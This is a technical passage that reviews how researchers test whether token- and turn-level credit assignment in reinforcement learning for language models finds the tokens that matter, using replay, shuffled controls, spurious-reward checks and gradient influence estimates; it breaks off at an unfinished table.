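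The formula makes this unsurprising. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability of the action's tokens without the outcome in the prompt, and $g$ the change when the outcome is added. Zhang's score is

$$q = e^{(\ell + g)/5},$$

divided by its average over the run and clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. If $\ell$ varies much more than $g$ from one action to the next, the score mostly ranks actions by $\ell$. This is the weakness that Chakrabarti and Indurthi pointed out, and the ratio they use in RELACE would leave only $g$. However, Zhang found no detectable correlation between $g$ and replay for the Qwen policy either, so removing $\ell$ might not be enough.

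Zhang doesn't conclude that hindsight credit contains no information about what mattered. The study's version of HCAPO also differs from the original because it uses its own wording for the outcome and omits the adjustments made in training.

### Changing the action that credit blames

If credit correctly identifies the turn where a run went wrong, changing that turn should rescue the run more often than changing another. Zhang tested this on 30 failed runs. In each run, Zhang selected the turn with the lowest credit among the four replayed, then chose whichever of its four alternatives had the most successes in the first bank. Zhang used the second bank to measure how well that choice worked.

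With hindsight credit, the chosen alternative succeeded in 10.2% of continuations, compared with 1.7% when the policy continued again from the original action at the same turn. The gain was 8.54 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 20.6), so changing the action helped.

This alone doesn't show that the credit had found the right turn, because picking the best of four alternatives also helps at a turn chosen at random, where the success rate was 6.9%. Using credit to choose the turn added 3.33 points, with an interval of −2.1 to 13.3, so the true advantage could be substantial or zero. In Zhang's simulations of the design, 30 runs would have detected a true advantage of 5 points less than half the time.

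Choosing the turn where the policy had been least confident gave the same average success rate as hindsight credit, 10.2%. The two methods picked the same turn in 23 of the 30 runs, as expected, since the hindsight scores follow likelihood so closely. Removing the outcome from the hindsight prompt changed the chosen turn in 7 runs but did not change the average success rate.

The judge's choices did about as well, at 10.4%, and their advantage over random turns was similarly uncertain. Any test that measures improvement after rewriting high-credit tokens needs the same comparison with random positions.

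### Training on the same kinds of credit

Credit that matches replay poorly may still be useful for training, since a baseline can reorder credit without changing the expected update. Zhang therefore also trained policies. One experiment compared seven training methods, with three random seeds each. The untrained policy succeeded on 42.2% of 128 held-out tasks. After training, average success was 44.0% with outcome rewards alone, 37.0% with hindsight credit, 39.3% with shuffled hindsight credit, 44.5% with the judge's credit and 40.9% with the judge's credit shuffled.

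All the planned comparisons were inconclusive because results varied widely between seeds. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was about 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison. The methods also did different amounts of training. Some gave many turns zero credit, which removed those turns from the batch, and the number of optimiser steps per round ranged from 8 to 112.

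A later pilot isolated the effect of the hindsight information. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been trained on ALFWorld, for six more updates, once with full hindsight credit and once with the outcome and the next observation blanked out of the scoring prompt. Both versions started out solving 77 of 128 tasks. The full version solved 72 after three updates and 70 after six, while the blanked version solved 70 and then 72.

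The final difference was −1.6 percentage points, with an interval of −10.2 to 7.0. Hindsight also had little chance to affect the result, because only 7 of the 96 rollout groups in the full version contained both successes and failures, and about 9% of turns received any hindsight credit. Zhang had planned to repeat the experiment with more seeds only if the difference was at least 5 points after six updates, and the pilot didn't meet that condition.

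## Whether better training results validate the credit

In most papers on token credit, the main evidence is that a policy trained with the credit did better than one trained without it. These papers don't replay or delete tokens. Better training results alone don't show that the credit found the right tokens, because a new credit scheme usually changes several things about the update at once, and the policy may benefit from any of them.

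Two methods that disagree about which tokens matter have both improved accuracy over their baselines. CreditFilter gives the most weight to the tokens the policy was least sure of. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, reduce the weight of tokens like "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", which are probably often among the uncertain ones. They told a policy that its finished solution was brilliant and correct, then that it was terrible and wrong, and measured how each message changed the probability of the tokens already written. They then reduced the credit of the tokens whose probabilities changed most. (Of the tokens whose probabilities changed clearly under both messages, 91–96% moved in the same direction, so the direction contained little information about correctness.) Better accuracy can't validate a method's credit, because it would then validate both giving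 such words more weight and giving them less.

### Four ways to weight the same tokens

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, made a more careful version of the argument, using random and inverted weights as controls. They divide each response into its reasoning $r$ and its final answer $a$. A pattern matcher then picks out up to ten spans of reasoning, such as equations and sentences. For each span $s_k$, they replace the text with padding tokens and measure how much less likely the policy finds the answer:

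$$I(s_k) = \log P_\theta(a \mid x, r) - \log P_\theta(a \mid x, r_{-s_k}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $r_{-s_k}$ is the reasoning with the padding in place. They rescale these importance scores to run from 0 to 1 within each response, and convert them into weights from 0.5 to 4. Three spans with importances of 100, 300 and 500 would get weights of 0.5, 2.25 and 4. Text outside the spans gets a weight of 1 and the answer gets 1.5. Each weight multiplies the response's advantage.

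The formula uses the answer the policy wrote, whether or not it was correct, so the scores measure how strongly that answer depends on a span and do not take the reward into account. The average importance was 221 in correct responses and 235 in wrong ones.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Each configuration ran for 500 steps with three random seeds. Besides the measured ("counterfactual") weights, they tried uniform weights of 1, random weights drawn separately for each token, and inverted weights that gave the most important spans the least weight. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds:

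| Model | Counterfactual | Random | Uniform | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 81.9 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 0.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.5 |

Counterfactual weights performed best on every model and inverted weights performed worst. But the gains over uniform weights were small, only 10 to 14 more problems solved out of 1,319. Only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$, against 0.112 and 0.125 for the others). With three seeds, a paired test needs an average gain of more than 4.3 standard errors to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the other two gains may be real but too small for this experiment to confirm. Accuracy averaged over all of training improved significantly on both Qwen models.

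Random weights matched uniform ones on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama and did 0.9 points worse on Qwen3-1.7B, so uneven weighting alone evidently didn't help. The significance tests don't compare counterfactual weights with random ones, so they don't address whether the counterfactual weights landed on better tokens. Judging by the spreads in the table, counterfactual weights beat random ones by more than four standard errors on Qwen3-1.7B but by only about two on the other models.

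### Did the four versions differ only in placement?

The four versions also differed in total weight. The loss divides by the number of tokens regardless of their weights, so a higher average weight means a larger gradient. Uniform weights average 1. Random weights, drawn evenly between 0.5 and 4, average 2.25. Another result in the paper implies that the counterfactual weights average between about 2.0 and 2.5, because the 26.3% of tokens with the highest importance had weights above 3.3 and received 42.5% of the total weight.

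The counterfactual version therefore had a gradient scale more than twice that of the uniform version. An optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would cancel most of this constant factor, but plain gradient descent wouldn't. The uniform version also lacked the special weight of 1.5 on answer tokens. That weight is below the average token weight in the other versions, so it gives the answer a smaller share of the update than uniform weighting does, although Khandoga and colleagues call it a boost.

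Random weights match the counterfactual weights better in scale but poorly in concentration. Because each token gets its own draw, the weights average out over longer text. A 20-token equation would get an average weight of 2.25, give or take 0.23, whereas the counterfactual version could give the whole equation a weight of 4. At the level of whole steps, the random version was close to uniform. Shuffling the measured weights among the spans would have been a stricter control.

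Because inverting the weights harmed training, Khandoga and colleagues conclude that their method captures "genuine causal structure rather than noise". The consistent order suggests that the scores contain something useful. But importance also correlated with span length (0.56) and varied with the type of content. Chains of equations appeared in 28.3% of the most important spans and 2.5% of the least important. A simple rule that favoured long spans and equations might have worked just as well, and its inverse just as badly, without anyone measuring what the answer depended on.

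One of their examples also makes the causal reading doubtful. The problem asks how many of 36 dishes Oliver can eat if he avoids mango. The sentence "Break down the problem step by step" has the third-highest importance of nine spans, at 387. The calculation that produces the answer, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, has the lowest, at 102. Khandoga and colleagues say it scores low because the subtraction is mechanical once the mango dishes are known. It may also score low because the next line repeats the 28. The highest score, 806, would mean that masking one line made the answer $e^{806}$ times less likely, which isn't believable for a two-digit number. Either the answer span was much longer than the number or the scores are in different units.

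The method gave no consistent benefit on programming problems, where its best result was 53.7% against 54.2% for uniform weights. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that correctness in code depends on many parts at once and that their pattern matcher, built for arithmetic, missed loops and function calls. This is reasonable, but factors other than the accuracy of the credit could then also explain improvements in training.

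### What a shuffled control isolates

Weights can change how much a whole response counts, or shift emphasis between the tokens inside it. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects algebraically. Take a response of $T$ tokens, with weight $w_t$ and log-probability gradient $g_t$ for each token, and averages $\bar w$ and $\bar g$. Write each weight as $\bar w + (w_t - \bar w)$ and each gradient as $\bar g + (g_t - \bar g)$, then multiply out and average over the response. The cross terms disappear because deviations from an average sum to zero, which leaves

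$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t g_t = \bar w\,\bar g + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w_t - \bar w)(g_t - \bar g).$$

The first term is the update we would get by giving every token the average weight. The second is a covariance that depends on which weight goes with which gradient. If we randomly permute the weights within the response, the expected weight at every position is $\bar w$, so the covariance term is zero in expectation, while the total weight and its concentration stay the same. A shuffled control therefore isolates the effect of where the weights are placed. Unlike the invariance under baselines, this result holds for a fixed batch, without averaging over new samples.

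For example, suppose three tokens have gradients of 1, 2 and 6 for one parameter, and weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The average gradient is 3 and the average weight is 1, so the first term is 3. The weighted average is (0.5 + 1 + 12)/3 = 4.5, so the covariance term is 1.5. Moving the weight of 2 to the first token makes the covariance term −1, and moving it to the second makes it −0.5. The covariance term averages zero across the three placements, but it isn't zero in any of them.

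A shuffled control therefore removes the placement effect only on average, and each shuffle adds some noise to the update. Giving every token the response's average weight removes the term exactly. Han and colleagues trained a vision-language model with both controls. Their own method compares each token's internal state with those typical of better and worse responses, taking into account how closely the state matches the image. The average accuracy on four benchmarks was:

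| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 60.42% |
| Each response's average weight | 61.16% |
| Shuffled within each response | 59.85% |
| Full method | 62.72% |

The full method beat the shuffled version by 2.87 points, but that overstates the value of good placement. It beat the version with average weights, which has no placement effect or shuffling noise, by only 1.56 points, and the rest of the gap is the shuffled version doing worse than the averaged one. Counting some responses more than others accounted for another 0.74 points of the gain over uniform weights. Han and colleagues averaged repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

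The paper also states that the algebra describes only one update from one set of parameters. After that update, each version writes different responses and computes different weights, so a gap in final accuracy reflects differences that build up during training as well as the original difference in where credit was placed.

### Progress credit no better than random credit

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing policies after a single update. The agent, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, handles customer requests for an online shop by looking up records and changing a database. A verifier checks the final state of the database. For each random seed, all versions of the agent were trained on the same batch of rollouts and differed only in how the rollouts were scored or the credit was divided.

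The reward was the share of the required database changes that the agent had made. One version gave every turn the rollout's full advantage. A second divided the advantage among turns according to how much each one had advanced the database towards the correct state. The third used the same shares as the second but assigned them to random turns. Zhou and colleagues then measured what fraction of the required changes to existing fields the policy made on new tasks:

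| Credit | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Uniform | 0.563 |
| On turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Shuffled onto random turns | 0.513 |

Credit on the turns that made progress (progress credit) did worse than uniform credit and about as well as credit on random turns (shuffled credit). Shuffled credit had only four seeds instead of five. On those four, it was 0.014 ahead of progress credit, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so either could have a sizeable advantage. A second benchmark, with eight seeds, gave more precise results. Progress credit was 0.036 below uniform credit and shuffled credit was 0.034 below, and the interval for the difference between progress and shuffled credit lay within ±0.031.

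Zhou and colleagues attribute this to coverage, meaning how many of the necessary steps receive credit. In 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress happened on one turn, the final write to the database. But success took five to eight tool calls, because the agent had to do things like look up an order before exchanging it. Uniform credit reinforces all of these calls, while credit on a single turn reinforces only a small part of the chain, whichever turn receives it. In a small artificial task, concentrated credit outperformed uniform credit only when the verifier could check about four-fifths of the necessary steps separately.

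Uniform credit also assigns more total credit than the other two versions in this experiment, because it gives every turn the full advantage while they divide it. However, a limit on the size of the gradient made the applied updates equally large. Zhou and colleagues also ran a follow-up with exactly equal totals on a Llama-based model, using 20 seeds. Compared with spreading the credit over all turns, putting it on one turn lowered performance by 4.8 percentage points, and putting it on about three lowered it by 1.7. Spreading it over every tool call raised performance by 1.0 points, with an interval that included zero. Giving every turn the full advantage, as in the main experiment, added 3.3 points over the equal-total version, so the total amount of credit mattered as well as how many turns received it.

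The progress scores accurately recorded when the database moved towards the correct state, and they used information that uniform credit left out. Poor training results therefore don't refute credit as an explanation any more than good results confirm it.

The study covers a single policy update and is about turns, each made up of many tokens, so it doesn't show that concentrating credit on a few tokens within a turn would do similar harm. Haiyue Zhang's six-update pilot on household tasks was also about turns and was inconclusive.

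### Cases where shuffling hurt

For language models, the clearest evidence that it matters which tokens get which weights comes from DATC, which scores tokens by whether reinforcing them should raise the reward. Hu and colleagues shuffled DATC's weights within each response, so the same weights went to different tokens. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below the 37.4% that GRPO achieved with uniform weights.

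Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, found a similar effect for an agent that decides what to save from long conversations. During training, the agent answers test questions from its memory. The trainer then deletes the memory entry that an answer cited and has the agent answer again. If a right answer becomes wrong, the actions that created the entry earn extra credit, and if a wrong answer becomes right, they get a penalty. Accuracy was 77.5% with these deletion results, 70.2% without them and 70.5% with the results shuffled, so almost the entire gain depended on where the credit was placed. Jia and colleagues also replayed 300 memory operations and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between their credit and the replayed effects. This correlation is more direct evidence that the credit measured real effects, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent trained.

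Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, applied token credit to a model that generates videos. The tokens here are small regions of the video. A separate vision-language model answers questions about each video, such as whether sunglasses are visible, and the probability of the correct answers provides the reward. The gradient of that reward with respect to the frames determines how much weight each region gets. Scores on a standard benchmark, averaged over three runs, were:

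| Weights | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 54.54 |
| Shuffled | 53.70 |
| Map that ignores the reward | 55.48 |
| Full method | 57.69 |

Shuffling the weights removed slightly more than the whole gain. But Wang and colleagues shuffled them before the method smoothed them over neighbouring regions. Smoothing flattens scattered high weights more than a compact patch of them, so the shuffled maps may have been less concentrated as well as wrongly placed. Wang and colleagues accept that this control "does not isolate semantic alignment". The map that ignores the reward, which came from general visual features, gained 0.94 points, compared with 3.15 for the full method. Part of the benefit therefore came from coherent, uneven weighting unrelated to the reward.

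They also tested the maps without training anything. They put two videos side by side and asked about an object in one of them. If the maps follow the question, the half with that object should get more weight. That half got 52.7% on average, against 50% for uniform weights. A map that put all its weight on the correct half would have scored about 92% after smoothing. Changing the question mostly shifted weight between frames and only slightly between regions. The training gain would have suggested much more precise maps.

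### Gains without a meaningful reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy could improve a great deal even when its rewards were random. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

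Random rewards should have no effect on average, since every token is equally likely to get positive or negative credit. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping. The upper clipping limit removes a token's positive terms only after the token becomes 20% more likely, which is impossible for a token that already has a probability of 0.9. The lower limit can still remove its negative terms, so the net effect is to make tokens that were already likely even more likely. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote out computer code while solving problems, and its answers were better when it did. Training with random rewards made it do this more often.

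Wu, Zhang and colleagues then suggested in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that some of the gains came from test problems the model had seen before. When they gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time. It never did so on a newer benchmark. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement but random rewards didn't.

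These results matter for token credit because many token-credit experiments use Qwen models and public mathematics problems. If accuracy can rise when the reward contains no information, a rise doesn't show that the credit divided the reward correctly among tokens. Khandoga and colleagues' random weights don't test for this, because they multiply real rewards. A control with permuted rewards would test for this, and it should include a model from another family and problems written after the models were trained.

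### Which comparisons bear on placement

These experiments use several comparisons, and most of them test more than one thing:

| Comparison with the full method | What a gain could come from |
|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Placement, total weight, concentration, or counting some responses more |
| Independent random weights | Placement, or concentration on whole steps |
| Inverted weights | Useful placement by the full method, or harmful placement by its inverse |
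| Weights shuffled within each response | Placement, or avoiding the noise that shuffling adds |
| Each response's average weight | Placement within responses |
| Permuted rewards | Information in the reward |

Comparing the full method with uniform weights is the right test for an engineer who wants a better policy and doesn't need to know which part of the method helped. Finding out whether the positions mattered requires the shuffled and response-average controls, preferably from the same first batch and with enough seeds to measure small differences.

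A clear placement effect shows that updating the high-credit tokens more strongly helped, but not that those tokens led to the reward. The stronger updates might have helped because the policy was uncertain about those tokens and had more to learn there. Entropy weights, for example, might well beat their own shuffled version even though they rank tokens without using the reward. A stricter control would shuffle credit only among tokens of the same type and similar probability, such as digits the policy was about equally sure of. If the original credit still trained a better policy, uncertainty and token type could no longer explain the gain.

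## Tracing the policy update itself

Accuracy after training reflects many updates and millions of tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about what one token's credit did. A more direct test is to measure how much one token's credit in a single update changed the probability of a chosen piece of text, called the probe. The probe could be a flattering opening, a correct solution or a particular tool call.

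### Estimating one token's effect

Write $u_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of training token $i$, $c_i$ for its credit and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The basic update moves the parameters by $\eta \sum_i c_i u_i$. When the parameters move a short distance, the log-probability of the probe $b$ changes by roughly that movement's inner product with the probe's own gradient. This gives

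$$\log \pi_{\theta'}(b) - \log \pi_\theta(b) \approx \eta \sum_i c_i \,\big\langle u_i, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b) \big\rangle.$$

Each term is one token's contribution. The inner product is positive if making the token more likely also makes the probe more likely, and negative if it makes the probe less likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version of this formula with an error proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the learning rate halves the effect but reduces the error to a quarter.

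Suppose one token has a credit of 4 and an inner product of 0.01 with the probe, and another has a credit of 0.5 and an inner product of 0.2. Their contributions, before multiplying by the learning rate, are 0.04 and 0.10. The second token has an eighth of the credit but two and a half times the effect on the probe. With a different probe the order could reverse, so each probe needs its own map.

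The contributions describe one particular update step, including its noise. Like the credit scores, they depend on the trainer's baseline. The contributions of the word "We" still cancel across the four answers to 12 × 15.

### How credit spills over

Tokens affect each other's probabilities because they share parameters. This is easiest to see in the output layer, which multiplies the model's last hidden state $x$ by a matrix to get the logits. Let $\delta$ be the vector of pushes on the logits for a credit of 1, which is $1-p$ for the sampled token and minus its own probability for every other token. *ResRL* (2026) uses the fact that, for this matrix, the inner product of two tokens' gradients splits into two factors:

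$$\langle u_1, u_2 \rangle = \langle \delta_1, \delta_2 \rangle \, \langle x_1, x_2 \rangle.$$

If the policy gives "60" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4 after "120 +" in 12 × 15, reinforcing "60" gives pushes of (0.4, −0.4, 0) on "60", "50" and "48". The probe problem is 12 × 14, where the policy gives the correct number, "48", a probability of 0.7 and "60" a probability of 0.3. For the probe "48", the pushes are (−0.3, 0, 0.3), so the first factor is −0.12. The hidden states are probably similar because the two problems are nearly the same, so reinforcing a correct "60" in one would make the correct "48" less likely in the other, considering only the output layer.

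Hidden states tend to be similar even in unrelated contexts. Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity between different samples of 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another, and the lowest values were still above zero. If no two hidden states have a negative inner product, the output layer's part of the update raises a reinforced token's log-probability more than any other token's, in every context. The remaining layers contribute a second term, and Tomihari argues that the model needs this term to learn different things in different contexts.

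In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Wenlong Deng and colleagues (2025) measured spillover between whole responses. They sampled eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question, they took one GRPO step from the original parameters, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and reset the model. Some correct responses became less likely, even though every token in them had positive credit.

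They then repeated the steps with all negative credit set to zero. The correct responses gained much more, several times as much on many questions. The penalties on wrong responses had evidently been reducing these gains. On the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong responses were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

Their theory predicts which penalised tokens do the most damage. For each one, it multiplies the similarity of the prediction errors by the similarity of the hidden states, as in the formula above, and sums over the tokens of a correct response. The tokens with the highest sums often matched key steps in the correct solutions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools, and adds that wrong responses to which the policy gave low probability can do more harm because their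 prediction errors are larger.

The penalties had some benefit, however. On one model, performance on some questions improved less without them, and training without any penalties lowered average performance by 1.3%. The experiment shows that negative credit on one response can change the probability of another, which a credit map of either response would not show.

### What the estimate leaves out

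The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and the probe's gradient is (1, 1). One token's gradient, already multiplied by its credit, is (5, 0), and another's is (0, 1). Under plain gradient descent, their contributions are 5 and 1. If the typical size of recent gradients was about 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, the contributions under Adam are 0.5 and 10.

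Adam also averages gradients over time. With the usual setting, it applies only a tenth of a new gradient in the current step and the rest over later steps. Some of the probe's movement in this step therefore comes from tokens in earlier batches.

Junwei Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters in supervised training. They removed one example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run and recorded the change in loss on other data. They compared these changes with two estimates, one derived for plain gradient descent and one for AdamW. All the models were trained with AdamW, and the table gives some of the rank correlations:

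| Model and learning rate | Plain estimate | AdamW estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser improved the estimates everywhere, but they were still poor with large learning rates and long runs. The error accumulates with each later step. For two small image networks, the AdamW estimate ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained. This is encouraging for policy updates, where the estimate may have to cover only one or a few steps, but Junwei Deng and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

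Reinforcement learning adds clipping, which can remove tokens' terms from the update. This can happen from the second step on a batch, as the probability ratios move away from 1. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives that the variance of a token's ratio is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability. By that rule, the variance is 64 times higher at a probability of 0.2 than at 0.9.

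Rare tokens therefore hit the clipping limits much more often. In the paper's experiments, they dominated the gradient when the trainer took few steps per batch, but likely tokens came to dominate as the number of steps grew. In the same paper, the clipped gradient was about as long as the gradient from a single step on the same kind of data, but their directions differed by roughly 47 degrees.

An estimate based only on the first step could be wrong about which tokens contributed most. A better estimate would add up the contributions at every step, using the parameters at that step and the weight each token had after clipping. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which derives a token-level expansion for GRPO, leaves out clipping to simplify the algebra.

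### Repeating an update without one token's credit

A more exact check would run the update twice:

1. Save the parameters, the optimiser's state, the batch with its credit scores, and the random seeds.
2. Run the update normally and measure the probe's log-probability.
3. Go back to the saved state, set the chosen token's credit to zero and run the update again.
4. Measure the probe again. The difference is the effect of that token's credit.

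As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for individual tokens. Wenlong Deng and colleagues came closest by removing all negative credit at once.

Unlike replaying responses, the check has no sampling noise and needs no new rollouts, because it computes the log-probability of a fixed text in a single forward pass. The main remaining noise is numerical, and running the unchanged update twice would show how large it is.

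A single token may well have an effect below that level, since a batch of 512 responses with 2,000 tokens each contains about a million tokens. It would be more practical to remove the credit of a whole set, such as the 1% of tokens with the most credit, and compare this with doing the same for equally many random tokens. Credit multiplies a token's gradient, so removing the high-credit set should change the probe more. If it didn't, the credit map would be a very poor guide to that behaviour.

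The two runs should differ only in the chosen credit, so the second should use the same average weight and divide by the same number of tokens as the first. Many trainers also shrink the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so removing some tokens can make every other token count for more. Running the check with both the original scaling factor and a recomputed one would separate this side effect from the tokens' own contribution.

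With Adam, the check has to continue for several steps on the same later batches to capture the delayed part of the effect. Because of clipping and rescaling, the combined effect of several tokens may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. It would be sensible to run the exact check on a few hundred sets and use the first-order estimate for the rest only if it predicts those results well.

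If the probe is the phrase "Great question!", a rise in its log-probability doesn't show that the policy has become more flattering in general, since the policy might have shifted from one compliment to another. Comparing the log-probabilities of several hundred flattering and neutral responses to the same prompts would be a better measure. Sampling new responses before and after the update would test the behaviour itself, but it would bring back the sampling noise.

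### Tracing behaviour back to training records

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Yuzheng Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the gradient estimate to units larger than tokens to trace updates in PPO. Most of their experiments were on small control tasks and games, where each unit is a single action with its situation, reward and estimated advantage. They considered only one round of training at a time, because the updated policy collects new data after each round.

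They used two targets. The action target is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation, which is exactly a probe. The return target is

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat A(s,a)\big],$$

averaged over records from the policy at the start of the round, with $\hat A$ as the estimated advantage. It rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. A record's score is the inner product of its own training gradient with the target's gradient, added up over the optimisation steps in the round.

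The return scores revealed incorrect credit assignments. In FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, the most harmful records included poor moves with high positive advantages and good moves with negative ones. Hu and colleagues compared these advantages with averages over actual outcomes and found that many had the wrong sign.

In a driving simulation, the action scores for the habit of slowing down behind another car showed how spillover changed during training. Early on, the records that contributed most were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came from situations that resembled following a car. Towards the end, most scores were near zero and mostly noise. The same advantage on the same action could therefore affect the habit differently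 depending on when in training it occurred.

To validate the return scores, they removed the records with negative scores and repeated the round from the same starting policy. This mostly improved the return, while removing a similar number of random records mostly reduced it. This is good evidence that the negatively scored records were harmful as a group. It is weaker evidence about any one record, and it doesn't validate the action scores. The method also depends on the advantages being mostly right, since they define the return target. In one round where performance fell under ordinary PPO, removing the negatively scored records made it fall further.

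Filtering in every round let the policies match ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, treating each whole response as one record. Discarding about half the records in each round cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the formula for plain gradient descent to approximate Adam, and that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

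### Effects on later data

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, defines the missing counterfactual as removing one record from one optimisation step and continuing training for several rounds. The removal changes the final policy by shifting the parameters from which later steps start and by changing which data the later policies collect.

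RL-IF estimates both effects. It starts with the small shift in parameters caused by removing the record. At each later step, one matrix gives the effect of that shift on the next update with the data held fixed. From the next round onwards, a second matrix adds the effect of collecting different data. The record's score is the inner product of the final shift and the target's gradient.

Shixuan Liu and colleagues compared the scores with actual retraining over two rounds. They removed sets of records, collected new data with the changed policy, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and observed effects on two simulated robots:

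| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient inner product | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the effect on later data | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The plain inner product predicted the results of retraining only weakly, and on Ant its uncertainty was larger than the correlation. Following the shift through later steps helped, but even the full method reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Newly collected data make the observed effects noisy, so these correlations may understate the estimates' accuracy. Including the effect on later data made practically no difference. The paper warns that this may not hold in every setting, and two rounds leave little time for such effects to build up.

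A record's effect can change sign when it is measured over more rounds of training. In a simulated moon landing, some actions that steadied the lander seemed harmful when judged on the current round but helped over several. The one-round score is the relevant one for a claim about a single policy update, but it can't support a claim about what the token or record did to the finished model.

Filtering with RL-IF matched ordinary PPO with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average, even though its scores correlated only weakly with the effects of retraining.

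### From records to tokens

Both papers treat a language model's response as a single record, and neither scores individual tokens. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so the inner products can be split in the same way. Storing a separate gradient for every token would be hopeless, since each has as many entries as the model has parameters, but it isn't necessary. Let $q$ be the probe's gradient. For a small number $\varepsilon$,

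$$\langle u_i, q \rangle \approx \frac{\log \pi_{\theta + \varepsilon q}(a_i \mid s_i) - \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\varepsilon}.$$

We nudge the parameters by $\varepsilon q$, in the direction that makes the probe more likely, then score the whole batch again and measure how much each token's log-probability changes. Dividing that change by $\varepsilon$ gives the token's inner product. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the log-probability rises by 0.0002, the inner product is 0.2. One backward pass for the probe and one extra forward pass over the batch give the inner products for all tokens. To allow for Adam's rescaling, we can divide $q$ by the same typical gradient sizes before the nudge. The calculation needs high numerical precision because the differences are small.

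Validation is harder. The removal experiments support scores for groups of records in PPO, so a token method would need its own removal experiments with GRPO, using the same clipping and optimiser as the real run. The token-level experiment is cleaner in one respect, because setting one token's credit to zero doesn't change any other credit, whereas removing a whole response from a GRPO group changes the group's average reward and therefore the credit of every other response.

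Even a perfect estimate would explain only the effect of the credit that the trainer used. It could show that a high-credit token had little effect on a behaviour, or that a low-credit token had a large one, but it couldn't show that the credit was correct.

### Where trained models differ from their starting point

We can also compare the model before and after all of training, without tracing individual updates. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, did this with a 32-billion-parameter model and two versions of it trained on verifiable rewards. The study compared each trained version's next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position in text the trained version had written.

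The probabilities had barely changed at more than 83% of positions in the version trained with DAPO and at more than 98% in the other version, SimpleRL. Changes were larger on average near the start of a response and, to a lesser degree, near the end. Where a trained model clearly differed from the original, its most probable token was usually among the original's top three.

Meng and colleagues then swapped tokens between the models as they wrote. One model wrote the response, and the other chose the next token wherever their probabilities differed by more than a threshold, up to a set number of times. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the results were:

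| Model writing the response | Tokens replaced by the other model's choice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
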